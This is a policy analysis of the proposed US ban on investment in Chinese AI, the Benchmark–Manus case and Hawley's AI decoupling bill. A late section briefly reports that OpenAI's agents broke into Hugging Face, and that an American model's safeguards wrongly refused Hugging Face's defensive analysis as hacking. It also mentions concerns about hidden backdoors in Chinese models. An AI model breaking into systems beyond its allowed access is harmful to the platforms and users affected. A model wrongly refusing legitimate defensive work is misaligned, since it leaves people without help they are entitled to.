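A literal reading of the proposed ban would also cover companies not usually considered AI companies. Examples include a car-parts manufacturer that writes driver-assistance software and a private hospital group that builds its own tool for reading scans, because both develop systems that run on a model. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on how the final rule treats businesses that build AI only for their own use.

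### Chinese companies outside China

The COINS Act extended the programme to foreign companies under the "direction or control" of someone in a country of concern, but did not explain the phrase. Under the proposal, it would cover any company that a Chinese state body, business, citizen or permanent resident has the power to run. According to Rhodium Group, that power could come from voting shares, a contract or something else. For example, the Chinese founder of a robotics start-up in Singapore might keep 20 per cent of the shares, sell the rest to Europeans and retain a contractual right to appoint the chief executive. The founder's stake would be too small for Part 850's 50 per cent ownership test, but the contract would probably bring the company under Part 851. The founder would not have to live in China, since Chinese citizenship is enough.

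The proposal would also change the test for a company's principal place of business, basing it on where the company's main activities take place, whatever address it gives as its headquarters. Rhodium Group thinks this is meant to prevent a repeat of the Manus case, in which a Chinese AI start-up moved its legal home to Singapore. A company with a small Singapore office and all its engineers in Wuhan would still count as Chinese. If it moved its operations to Singapore too, it would pass this test but could still be covered because of who controls it.

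The proposal also brings back a test that Congress left out of the Act. According to the trade publication Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026), the rules would cover a company outside China if more than half of its revenue, income or spending is tied to its stakes in covered businesses. The Singapore company with a stake in a Shanghai chip designer would therefore stay covered, but it could argue that the Treasury has gone beyond the statute.

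Under Part 850, American executives of foreign companies only have to stay out of deals that would be prohibited for a US person. Part 851 would also require them to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. The new duty would matter most for chip deals, because the AI deals would all be prohibited and the executives would have to recuse themselves from those. Rhodium Group expects the duty to complicate such recusals. A French fund may not want an American partner to report its business to Washington, and the simplest way to avoid that is to keep Americans away from its China deals.

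The Act's country list includes Venezuela, but the Treasury says Venezuela does not currently meet the definition, which applies only while Nicolás Maduro is in power. That leaves China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Existing sanctions made the additions to the list look symbolic when Congress passed the Act. However, Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that Trump waived sanctions on Russia after a diesel deal, only days before the Treasury published its proposal. If such waivers become broader, the investment rules could become a real constraint on American investment in Russia.

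### Blacklists, small deals and exceptions

The proposal would prohibit a notifiable deal if the target company, or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries, is on certain government lists. Part 850 already does this with the Entity List and some other blacklists. The main addition is the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers part of China's military-industrial system. The proposal would also use a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern.

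Because this provision includes affiliates, it could block investment in companies that do no military work themselves. For example, an investor could normally buy a stake in a manufacturer of simple, older chips by reporting the deal, but the deal would be prohibited if the manufacturer's sister company were listed. The lists would have little effect on AI investment, because every covered AI investment would be prohibited whether or not the company is listed.

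Reports differ on whether small deals are exempt. Wiseman and Tang, writing for the Associated Press, say that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. Inside BCI says that this minimum applies only to deals that investors must report, so there is no minimum for prohibited deals. Inside BCI's account is more reliable because it separates the two kinds of deal, which the news report does not. By that account, the minimum would not help AI investors, and an engineer in California who put $5,000 into a former classmate's AI start-up in Shenzhen would break the rule.

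The proposal would keep Part 850's larger exceptions, which cover publicly traded shares and passive stakes in funds. According to Inside BCI, it also exempts bank lending and underwriting, and deals that fulfil binding capital commitments made before the final rule.

Under these exceptions, an American could keep buying shares in Alibaba, which develops some of the best-known Chinese models, but could not invest in the translation start-up in Chengdu. The distinction makes sense only if the Treasury is mainly worried about the help that comes with private investment. Someone who buys Alibaba shares on an exchange usually buys them from another shareholder, so the company gets neither new money nor advice.

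Outside AI, the proposal would prohibit investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, a sector that the Act does not name but allows the Treasury to add. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make drugs or biofuels, as well as developers of sequencing technology, laboratory automation and brain-computer interfaces. Most of these categories would have no technical threshold. In semiconductors, the ban would extend to radiation-hardened chips, optical components for data centres and high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large amounts. Investors would have to report deals with developers or manufacturers of any other chip.

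### The Treasury's reasons

Bessent said the rules would stop adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten national security, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The proposal repeats the argument about "intangible benefits" from Part 850. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can help develop military capabilities faster "just as surely as technology transfer can".

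All of this supports having a programme, but it does not explain why the ban should cover every AI developer. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury abandoned the thresholds on the grounds that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence for this, since it stayed well below the limit for prohibited deals.

But the Treasury can change a threshold that is out of date. It could have lowered the limit for prohibited deals from 10^25 operations to 10^23, which would have covered DeepSeek-V3 but not the translation app. It could also have kept a duty to report investments in smaller developers. That the most advanced models are hard to identify is a weak reason to ban investment in companies that are plainly not close to building one.

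A better argument for the ban is that companies change after they raise money. A venture investor usually keeps a stake for years, and a start-up that makes a shopping assistant today may later train a much larger model or sell to the police. Part 850 requires an investor to judge the company at the time of the deal. A flat ban would have stopped the early American investments in SenseTime without anyone having to predict the company's role in Xinjiang. This argument is persuasive for developers of general-purpose models and for companies working on image recognition or drones, but much weaker for a hospital group with one tool for reading scans.

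### Objections and replies

Trade groups objected to the proposal's breadth within days, mostly on behalf of biotechnology and small companies. John Crowley, head of the biotechnology association BIO, accepted the security rationale but warned, "We cannot restrict our way to success," according to MichBio's *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*. BIO fears that very broad rules will create uncertainty and weaken American companies. The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council added that young companies could lose access to scientific discoveries and partnerships they need.

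The Treasury acknowledges that the restrictions could themselves harm national security if they damage public health or American businesses, and it asks whether the rules on drugs should cover only advanced or frontier technologies. The same question applies to AI. An exemption for small models, or for companies that only adapt other people's models for ordinary commercial use, would remove many of the strangest results. But it would also bring back some of the judgements that the Treasury wants to avoid, because "ordinary commercial use" is itself an end-use test.

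The breadth of the AI ban may also raise a legal problem. The Act authorises the Treasury Secretary to set "technical parameters" for prohibited technologies, and an opponent could argue that a ban on every AI system sets no parameter. The Treasury could reply that the power to set a threshold includes the power to set it at zero. That reply is plausible, since the Act names AI systems as a sector and leaves the details to the secretary, but a rule with at least some technical limit would be easier to defend.

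Lawyers have focused on the cost of compliance. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that the rule would require "more substantial compliance programs", and the firm expects more work for investors, funds and financial institutions with business in China. Before the proposal, the Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, had already reviewed the first six months of Part 850 and asked for "clear, predictable, and operationally feasible rules", according to *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*.

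The proposal would make compliance cheaper for deals with obviously Chinese AI companies. Investors would no longer have to estimate training compute or ask about intended uses, because these deals would be banned regardless. Compliance would cost more in less obvious cases, such as a Singapore robotics company with a Chinese founder. The investor would have to study voting rights, contracts, citizenship and the location of the staff. The Treasury does not currently plan to publish a list of covered companies, so each investor would have to do this work alone.

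Supporters can point out that the Act will let investors request non-binding feedback. The Act also calls for a framework for voluntarily disclosing violations, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. But Skadden, another law firm, expects the guidance to be narrow. Its *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) also found that Congress had authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury had requested less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven people. A staff of that size would have trouble giving quick answers about a ban that could cover most private technology companies in China.

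The same shortage could limit enforcement. In July 2026 the Treasury fined a company called Amidi $200,000, the first penalty under the programme, and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security*. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, expects the final changes to be "more enforcement-minded". If they are not, the ban will mainly burden investors who take care to comply, because others will face little risk of a penalty.

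The objection about foreign competitors is the hardest to answer. The rules do not bind a European venture firm or a Gulf sovereign wealth fund unless an American controls it or directs the deal, so either could replace an American investor who has to withdraw. The Chinese company would still get its money, and the foreign fund would get the profits and the early look at the technology. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury itself worries about this in biotechnology, where European drug companies could keep using Chinese research that American rivals could not invest in. Rhodium also warns that the rules could make American staff a liability for foreign companies.

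The Treasury's answer is to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules. The Act encourages this, and the European Union began considering a similar programme in 2025, according to Skadden. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners further, using the economic security provisions in recent trade agreements. Until they agree, Chinese AI companies can still raise money elsewhere, so the ban can deprive them only of American advice and contacts. It will therefore achieve much only if American investors offer start-ups something that European or Gulf investors could not.

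## Benchmark's investment in Manus and the evidence on US capital in Chinese AI

In April 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm and early investor in eBay, Uber and Twitter, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, a start-up with Chinese founders, at a valuation of about $500 million. The deal was the first prominent test of Part 850, which had taken effect months earlier. Butterfly Effect's product, Manus, is an AI agent that can research a subject or build a website with little supervision. Manus had opened to invited users the month before the investment, and people were reselling the invitations, according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026).

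Benchmark did not notify the Treasury of the deal. Other technology investors publicly attacked the deal, and the Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the rules covered it and, if not, why not.

### Two arguments for not reporting

Several large American law firms had advised Benchmark that it had nothing to report, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). They gave two reasons, each sufficient on its own.

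They first argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product that runs on other companies' models. It used Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and the company fine-tuned some of the models but did not train its own. This does not fully settle whether Part 850 covered Manus, because a product built on someone else's model can still be an AI system under the rule, and fine-tuning can count as developing one. But Manus was a general-purpose assistant, so the computing threshold probably mattered more than the listed uses.

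Part 850 does not clearly settle whether an investor in a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations by the usual formula, roughly one five-hundredth of the 10^23 that triggers a report. If the original developer trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, that training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or 35 times the threshold. The investor would then have to report only if the original training counts.

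Semafor noted that Manus might be advancing AI without training models. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and many recent gains in AI have come from improving how models are run. Part 850's threshold counts only training, so Benchmark could have been right about the law even if Manus was advancing AI, as its critics argued.

The lawyers also argued that the company was not Chinese. Its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, its employees worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and it kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies. This argument looks weaker because the Part 850 test also depends on a company's main place of business and its owners, and the start-up had Chinese founders and investors. The location of its data is not part of the test.

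The Treasury has not announced a result, and its first penalty under the programme went to a different company. Benchmark could not have asked for a ruling in advance, because the Treasury still had no procedure for advisory opinions in May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026).

### Singapore, Meta and Beijing

By June 2025 the company was moving its headquarters to Singapore and shrinking its team in China. Rhodium Group suggests that this made it hard for the Treasury to justify its review, but the Treasury had begun its inquiry by early May, and coverage under Part 850 depends on a company's status at the time of the investment. The move mattered more for later investors, who could argue that they were buying into a Singaporean company. It was unclear how much of the business had to leave China for that argument to work, and the Treasury's proposed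 test for place of business is meant to settle such cases.

Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion, about four times its valuation eight months earlier. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to Fortune (2025). Those terms closely resemble Part 850's exemption for buying out all of a company's Chinese owners, so the American rules were not an obvious obstacle to the deal.

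Caixin's *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry said on 8 January 2026 it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and outbound investment. In late March several news organisations reported that the authorities had stopped some Manus executives from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced that it had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). Meta said the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law", according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

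The NDRC acted under China's rules for reviewing foreign investment, even though the company had dissolved its original Chinese entity. Morgan Lewis explains that China's list of controlled technology exports had no specific entry for large language models or AI agents. The investment rules, by contrast, cover "important information technology" in general and let officials undo a completed deal. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) defended the decision on the grounds that the company had done most of its early research in China with Chinese engineers. It is hard to see when a company would stop being Chinese by that reasoning, since the origin of its early research cannot change.

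Undoing the deal was awkward because Benchmark had already paid out the proceeds to its own investors, The Information reported. Meta nevertheless cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Next Web (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers planned to buy the company back for $2 billion and that it might become a joint venture incorporated in China. They included the technology group Tencent, the venture firm ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm. By July, Tencent was negotiating to become the largest shareholder (Dina, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, 2026). In August, Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would delete some data users had generated since the acquisition (eWeek, *Manus Separates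 From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*, 2026).

Morgan Lewis thinks the order also weakens the position of American investors in similar companies. If Beijing can still undo a sale after a company has left China, the Treasury may conclude that the company never really left. This is a reasonable warning about how officials might think, but a weaker legal argument. Part 850 is based on location and ownership, and the proposed control test depends on who can direct a company's management, which is different from the power to block a sale. If the power to block a sale counted as control, an American company would count as Chinese whenever it needed Beijing's approval for a merger.

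### Whether Chinese AI companies need American money

The case for restricting investment combines three claims: that American money is scarce for Chinese AI companies; that American investors bring contacts, know-how and credibility; and that withholding all of this slows China's military AI. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others.

The most widely cited data on US investment in Chinese AI come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, to find investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *US investors poured billions into Chinese AI firms*, 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 per cent of the 2,299 deals in the data. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 per cent of the $110 billion that Chinese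 AI companies raised in total.

The $40.2 billion is the total value of the funding rounds that included American investors, not the amount Americans invested. If an American firm put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. Crunchbase does not list each investor's contribution, so the American total is unknown. If Americans supplied a quarter of the money, for example, they would have provided about $10 billion, or 9 per cent of all funding.

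Newer figures come from the data company PitchBook, in an analysis by Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market*, and from another data company, Dealroom, whose findings China Innovation Watch summarised. The three sets of figures measure different things:

| Data | What the share measures | Earlier years | Recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Chinese AI deals with an American investor, as a share of total value | 37% (2015–2021) | None |
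| PitchBook | Chinese AI venture deals with any foreign investor, as a share of total value | 9–10% at the peak (2018–2021) | 3.7% in 2023; 7.1% in 2025 |
| Dealroom | American investors' share of start-up funding in China, all sectors | Over 20% (2017–2018) | Under 2% in early 2025 |

PitchBook's peak figure covers investors from every foreign country, yet it is only about a quarter of CSET's figure for Americans alone. CSET's data are not limited to venture deals, which may explain part of the difference. The databases may also differ in whether they classify the Chinese arm of an American firm as foreign. The gap is too large to treat either percentage as a precise measure of American involvement.

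PitchBook and Dealroom data both show that the foreign share fell well before Part 850 took effect in January 2025, so the rules themselves cannot have caused that fall. Tng and George attribute the weaker market to slower growth in China, tighter global finance and geopolitical tension. The prospect of American restrictions may also have contributed, because Congress had considered regulating some outbound investment since 2016 and President Biden signed his order in August 2023.

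The decline has not been steady. In 2026, up to 12 April, deals with foreign investors made up 21.6 per cent of the value of Chinese AI venture deals but only 2.9 per cent of their number. That is about $2 billion in roughly eight deals, so a single large investment could account for most of the increase.

Chinese AI companies have much less venture money than American ones. US firms attracted $194 billion in AI venture investment in 2025 and Chinese firms $13.9 billion, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, by PitchBook's count. Before Manus, Ji published a series of open models that imitated OpenAI's reasoning system o1, and wrote that his limited time and money would probably keep him from finishing the work. McHenry pointed out that China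 exports a lot of capital, but a country with plenty of savings can still have few investors willing to risk them on a young company.

Opponents of the restrictions reply that Chinese money, much of it from the state, is replacing foreign money. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. Established companies can also sell shares in Hong Kong. Four Chinese AI and chip companies, including the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, listed there within eight days in January 2026 and raised $2.4 billion. The restrictions exempt publicly traded shares, which are one of the main ways foreign money reaches Chinese AI.

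Lack of money is therefore a problem for young Chinese companies, but an American ban would add little to it because US investors' share of funding is already so small. Companies as well known as Moonshot, which raised $700 million in January 2026, should manage without American investors.

### What investors bring besides money

CSET's other findings give more support to the argument about know-how. Of the deals with American investors, 91 per cent were at the venture stage, when founders are most likely to need advice, introductions and a respected backer. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported CSET's view that these intangible benefits often set American investment apart.

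This shows that Americans invested at a time when their help could have mattered, but not how much difference they made. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar start-ups with and without American backers. Even then, the backed companies might do better because American firms chose the most promising ones.

A foreign fund can replace some of these benefits but perhaps not all. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund can match Benchmark's $75 million, but its reputation is unlikely to help as much with American customers or a buyer such as Meta.

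Manus complicates the argument, because its American ties drew it away from China. Within about two months of the investment, the company was moving to Singapore, and by the end of the year its owners had agreed to sell it to an American company. This was part of a wider pattern. Morgan Lewis reports that American investors commonly require companies with Chinese origins to move key staff abroad and stop serving the Chinese market. Some contracts also require a company to buy back the investors' shares if regulators act against it.

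Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a related argument when a Senate hearing turned to Benchmark's investment. He said America's greatest advantage in digital technology had been to attract the world's best people and give them access to venture capital. On this view, investment can draw talent away from a rival country as well as strengthen that country. Delian Asparouhov, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, took the opposite view and called Benchmark's partners "assets to China".

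Smith's argument fits events up to December 2025 better, but it is not an argument against regulation itself, because American investors may have demanded the moves partly to stay clear of Part 850. Without the rules, the company might have kept both its American backers and its Chinese operations. The argument is strongest for deals that require a company to leave China, and it does not justify allowing investment in a company that stays.

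Opponents also warn that Washington will know less about Chinese companies if Americans stop investing in them. Investors see financial accounts and product plans that outsiders do not. But the government learns of these only if investors share them, and Benchmark's lawyers advised that the firm did not even have to report its deal. A duty to report would protect this source of information better than either a ban or no rule.

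### The link to military AI

The claim that cutting investment slows military AI has the least evidence behind it. It is true only if American help improves a company's technology, that technology reaches the armed forces or security services, and no other investor would provide the same help.

In February 2024 the House Select Committee on China, which Rhodium Group credits with prompting the COINS Act, published an investigation of five American venture firms. It reported that they had invested more than $3 billion in Chinese companies working on critical technologies. Some of those companies had ties to the military or to state surveillance.

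Such an investigation can establish that American money reached companies of concern. But because the committee chose five firms to scrutinize, its findings cannot show how common such investments were. They also cannot show what the companies would have achieved without American backers. CSET's figures cannot show this either, because they measure deals rather than military results.

Investment in Chinese AI fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, from $23.3 billion to $7.8 billion, yet DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. This suggests that a modest reduction in venture funding will not reliably hold back the most capable developers, though more money might have produced better models sooner.

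Supporters can answer that the government need not prove a measurable delay before it stops Americans from helping a military supplier. That is a sound reason to prohibit investment in companies known to do military or surveillance work, but it is much less useful for judging a company like Manus, where any military benefit is remote and the investment may draw engineers abroad.

### What about 100 notifications can show

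The programme itself has produced little evidence. US Treasury officials counted roughly 100 notifications in 21 months, or about 57 a year. That is almost exactly the annual average number of Chinese AI deals with American investors that CSET found between 2015 and 2021.

The match between CSET's count and the number of notifications is a coincidence, so it doesn't show that the rules have deterred nobody. CSET counted AI deals of every size, whereas the notifications include chip deals and leave out AI companies below the thresholds. Several investors in one funding round may also each file a notification.

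PitchBook's figures suggest that venture deals in AI may be a minority of the notifications. PitchBook recorded 1,013 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Fewer than 3 per cent of them, or about 30 at most, included foreign investors, some of whom were not American.

A low number of notifications could reflect strong deterrence, because an investor who abandons a deal has nothing to report. It could equally reflect weak demand for Chinese investments or poor compliance. Benchmark's investment would not appear in the total unless the firm filed later. The Treasury says it has been closely monitoring deals that may have been prohibited or that investors did not report, but it does not say how many there are.

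The notifications show that some Americans kept investing in the regulated sectors and were willing to tell the government. To measure deterrence, researchers could compare American and European investors in the same Chinese industries before and after January 2025. Both groups faced China's slowdown, but only the Americans had to follow the new rules.

### China's own restrictions

Even that comparison is becoming harder to interpret, because China has begun to restrict American investment too. According to Geopolitechs, Bloomberg reported three days before the Manus order that Beijing was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American money. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* reports that officials have since told AI start-ups, including Moonshot and StepFun, to refuse such money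 unless they have clearance. The authorities have also widened travel restrictions on leading AI researchers at private companies.

New rules on Chinese investment abroad took effect on 1 July 2026. They require approval for the overseas transfer or use of technologies, services and related data that are subject to export controls, according to FinanceAsia's *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*. The Next Web describes a broader framework, in which the movement of intellectual property or key staff can trigger a review even if the company being sold is not formally Chinese. How far the rules apply to AI agents may depend on whether Beijing adds such agents to its list of controlled exports.

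Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the Manus case was probably one of the reasons for the rules but does not see them as a general turn against investment abroad. The effect on AI companies could still be severe, because a founder in Beijing who wants American money may now need official permission to accept it and may be unable to move the technology and staff to Singapore first.

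Beijing's restrictions are evidence against the idea that leading Chinese AI companies depend on American capital, since officials would be unlikely to turn away money they thought essential. The restrictions fit the argument about know-how better. Chinese officials seem to worry that contact with American investors will lead people and technology to leave the country, while American officials worry that it will give Chinese companies expertise. Both can be right about different companies. But Beijing's controls make another sale like the one to Meta unlikely, so similar investments would probably not bring the United States the main benefit that defenders of Benchmark's investment could claim.

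## Senator Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China

The COINS Act restricts outbound investment and leaves technology to the export rules. In January 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would cover both, along with imports and joint research. Days earlier, DeepSeek had drawn wide attention with R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on a much smaller budget. Ben Brooks, an AI research fellow at Harvard, called Hawley's bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI", according to TechInformed.

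### Four bans and their definitions

The text, U.S. Congress' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), contains four bans:

| Ban | What Americans could not do | Start | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | Send AI technology or intellectual property to China, or move it within China | 180 days after enactment | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
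| Imports | Bring in AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China | 180 days after enactment | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Research | Do AI research or development in China, or with or for a Chinese entity, or share research information with one | Immediately | A fine of $100 million for an organisation or $1 million for an individual |
| Investment | Hold a stake in, or lend to, a Chinese AI company with certain military, surveillance or human rights links | One year after enactment | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

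The bill's definition of AI ends with "any other artificial or automated system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, help with decisions, collect data or interact with people. A payroll spreadsheet fits that description. Gupta and Reddie (2025) concluded in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the definition covers all software in existence.

The trade bans apply to any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. The bill's examples include memory, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services made or supplied to run AI. Since almost any program counts as AI, the condition that these products be made or supplied to run it excludes very little. Read literally, the bill would stop imports of ordinary laptops made in China. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write detailed rules and would presumably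 interpret the ban more narrowly, but the text gives it no threshold.

The bill's definition of a Chinese "entity of concern" covers every Chinese university, research laboratory and company, whether or not it has military ties. It also covers European companies whose shares trade mainly in Hong Kong.

The investment ban is narrower. It covers Chinese companies that do AI research or make products that incorporate it, but only if they also assist China's policy of military-civil fusion, help develop surveillance or are "implicated in human rights abuses". Hawley's press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, leaves out those extra conditions and says that the bill would stop US companies from investing in Chinese AI development.

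The Treasury's October 2026 proposal goes further than the bill on private investment. Part 851 would stop an American from investing in the Chengdu translation start-up, while Hawley's bill would allow it as long as the company had no military, surveillance or human rights link. But the bill's research ban would stop the investor from helping to improve the model.

### How the bill would affect four Americans

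Latin Times reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison, but that maximum applies only to wilful violations. Prosecutors would have to prove more than an innocent download of R1's weights, although civil penalties would not require wilfulness. It is also unclear whether downloading the weights would count as importing them. The bill takes its definition of "export" from ECRA, which includes transmissions, but it does not define importation. If a student in Ohio downloaded the file from a server in Virginia, somebody else had arguably already brought it into the country.

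The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Hawley Proposes Bill Limiting American and Chinese Interaction on AI*, interprets the bill as also prohibiting the use of Chinese AI. The bill's text does not state such a prohibition, and a student who already had a Chinese model's file could apparently keep running it. Downloading a technical report from DeepSeek's own website might carry more legal risk, because the bill forbids a US person to transfer AI research information "directly to or from" a Chinese entity.

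A professor in Michigan who writes a paper on machine learning with a colleague at a Beijing university would clearly break the research ban. The university is an entity of concern whatever the paper is about, and the bill has no exception for basic research or work intended for publication. The professor could be fined up to $1 million, forfeit federal grants and lose eligibility for new ones for five years. The bill would also add the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, so a professor with a green card could face deportation.

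Under Hawley's bill, an American company could not publish its model's weights without legal risk. The bill omits the current exclusion for published material, and Gupta and Reddie argue that an export would occur whenever a Chinese entity downloaded publicly posted code. The company could block Chinese internet addresses, but someone in another country, such as Singapore, could still download the file and pass it on. A ban on publication would also invite a free-speech challenge, because American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech.

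If the pension fund owns shares in Alibaba, which clearly does AI research because it develops the Qwen models, the fund would have to judge whether Alibaba also assists military-civil fusion or meets one of the other conditions, without an official list to consult. Gupta and Reddie point out that the bill never defines being "implicated" in human rights abuses, and suggest borrowing a definition from existing US law. If the fund knew that Alibaba met the conditions, it would have to sell its shares within a year. It could not keep the exposure through an index fund or a derivative either, because the bill counts indirect interests. The COINS Act, by contrast, exempts publicly traded shares.

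### Hawley's reasons

Hawley said that preserving America's economic lead meant "cutting China off from American ingenuity and halting the subsidization of CCP innovation". On X he asked why the United States was letting companies like Microsoft help China develop DeepSeek and other AI.

These are reasons to restrict exports, research and investment, but they do not explain the import ban, because an American who downloads a free Chinese model gives China no technology and usually no money. The press release calls DeepSeek "data-harvesting", which suggests another reason. That is a reasonable worry about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company's servers. Someone who runs the weights on a private computer does not have to send DeepSeek anything, but the bill does not distinguish between using the app and running the weights privately.

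The complaint about Microsoft is more relevant, since the company runs a large AI laboratory in China. Gupta and Reddie defend such laboratories, arguing that the American parent owns their research. They cite the Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model from Microsoft Research Asia that won a best-paper award at a leading conference. They expect the investment ban to end this work, but the research ban would do so more directly, because it forbids Americans to develop AI in China even for an American employer. Hawley's supporters could reply that owning the patents does not stop a laboratory's engineers from later taking their skills to a Chinese company.

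### The cost to research and open-source software

Gupta and Reddie report that 19 per cent of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese ones have an American co-author. A ban on collaboration would therefore affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research. The figures do not support their inference that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse. Each joint paper counts once for each country, so the percentages differ only because China publishes more. For example, 1,900 joint papers would be 19 per cent of 10,000 American papers and 10 per cent of 19,000 Chinese ones.

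The import ban would also reach software that American companies use every day. Engineers at Chinese organisations have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, the mathematics library NumPy, and vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. The bill does not specify how much Chinese code would make a project Chinese. Companies would struggle to identify the Chinese code they use, because many still do not know where all the components in their software come from.

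China has been developing MindSpore, its own alternative to PyTorch, and adapting it to Huawei's Ascend chips. Gupta and Reddie consider this a loss to the United States, because the same engineers could have been improving PyTorch for everyone. A supporter of the bill could argue instead that China is already separating its software from America's, so the United States would lose less by cutting the remaining ties.

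Enforcement would also be difficult. Gupta and Reddie describe the Justice and Commerce Department teams that would have to monitor compliance as "threadbare". Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that a ban on models that anyone can download could be nearly impossible to enforce. That is probably true for individuals, but a large company with lawyers and government contracts would be unlikely to build a product on an illegal model. The import ban would therefore mainly affect businesses, and many more of them use Chinese models now than when Hawley wrote the bill.

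### American companies' use of Chinese models

In October 2026, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The ranking doesn't measure the whole American market, because it counts tokens rather than customers or spending and leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run downloaded weights themselves.

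Several US companies use Chinese AI models. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Anysphere, which SpaceX now owns, built the Composer 2 model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

Low prices and adequate quality explain much of this. But not every company that uses Chinese models depends on them. Airbnb says it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and uses Chinese ones only through approved American providers. An import ban would probably require such a company to spend some money and engineering time, but would not shut down its service. It would do more harm to a start-up whose main product runs on Kimi.

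Chinese models can also be useful when American ones refuse a task. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face asked an American closed-weight model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. This is a good argument for letting defenders run capable open-weight models, but an American one with similar abilities would have worked equally well.

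Supporters of restrictions worry about security and reliance on a rival state. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, says risks remain even when companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. Officials have discussed possible hidden backdoors, for example. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists a lack of guardrails among the features of Chinese models that alarm national security officials.

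Beijing could also cut off the supply of Chinese models. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Chinese officials were considering export restrictions on the country's AI technology, including open weights. Americans could keep the models they had already downloaded, but they might not get newer versions. That is a reason to have alternatives ready, but an import ban would cause the same loss immediately.

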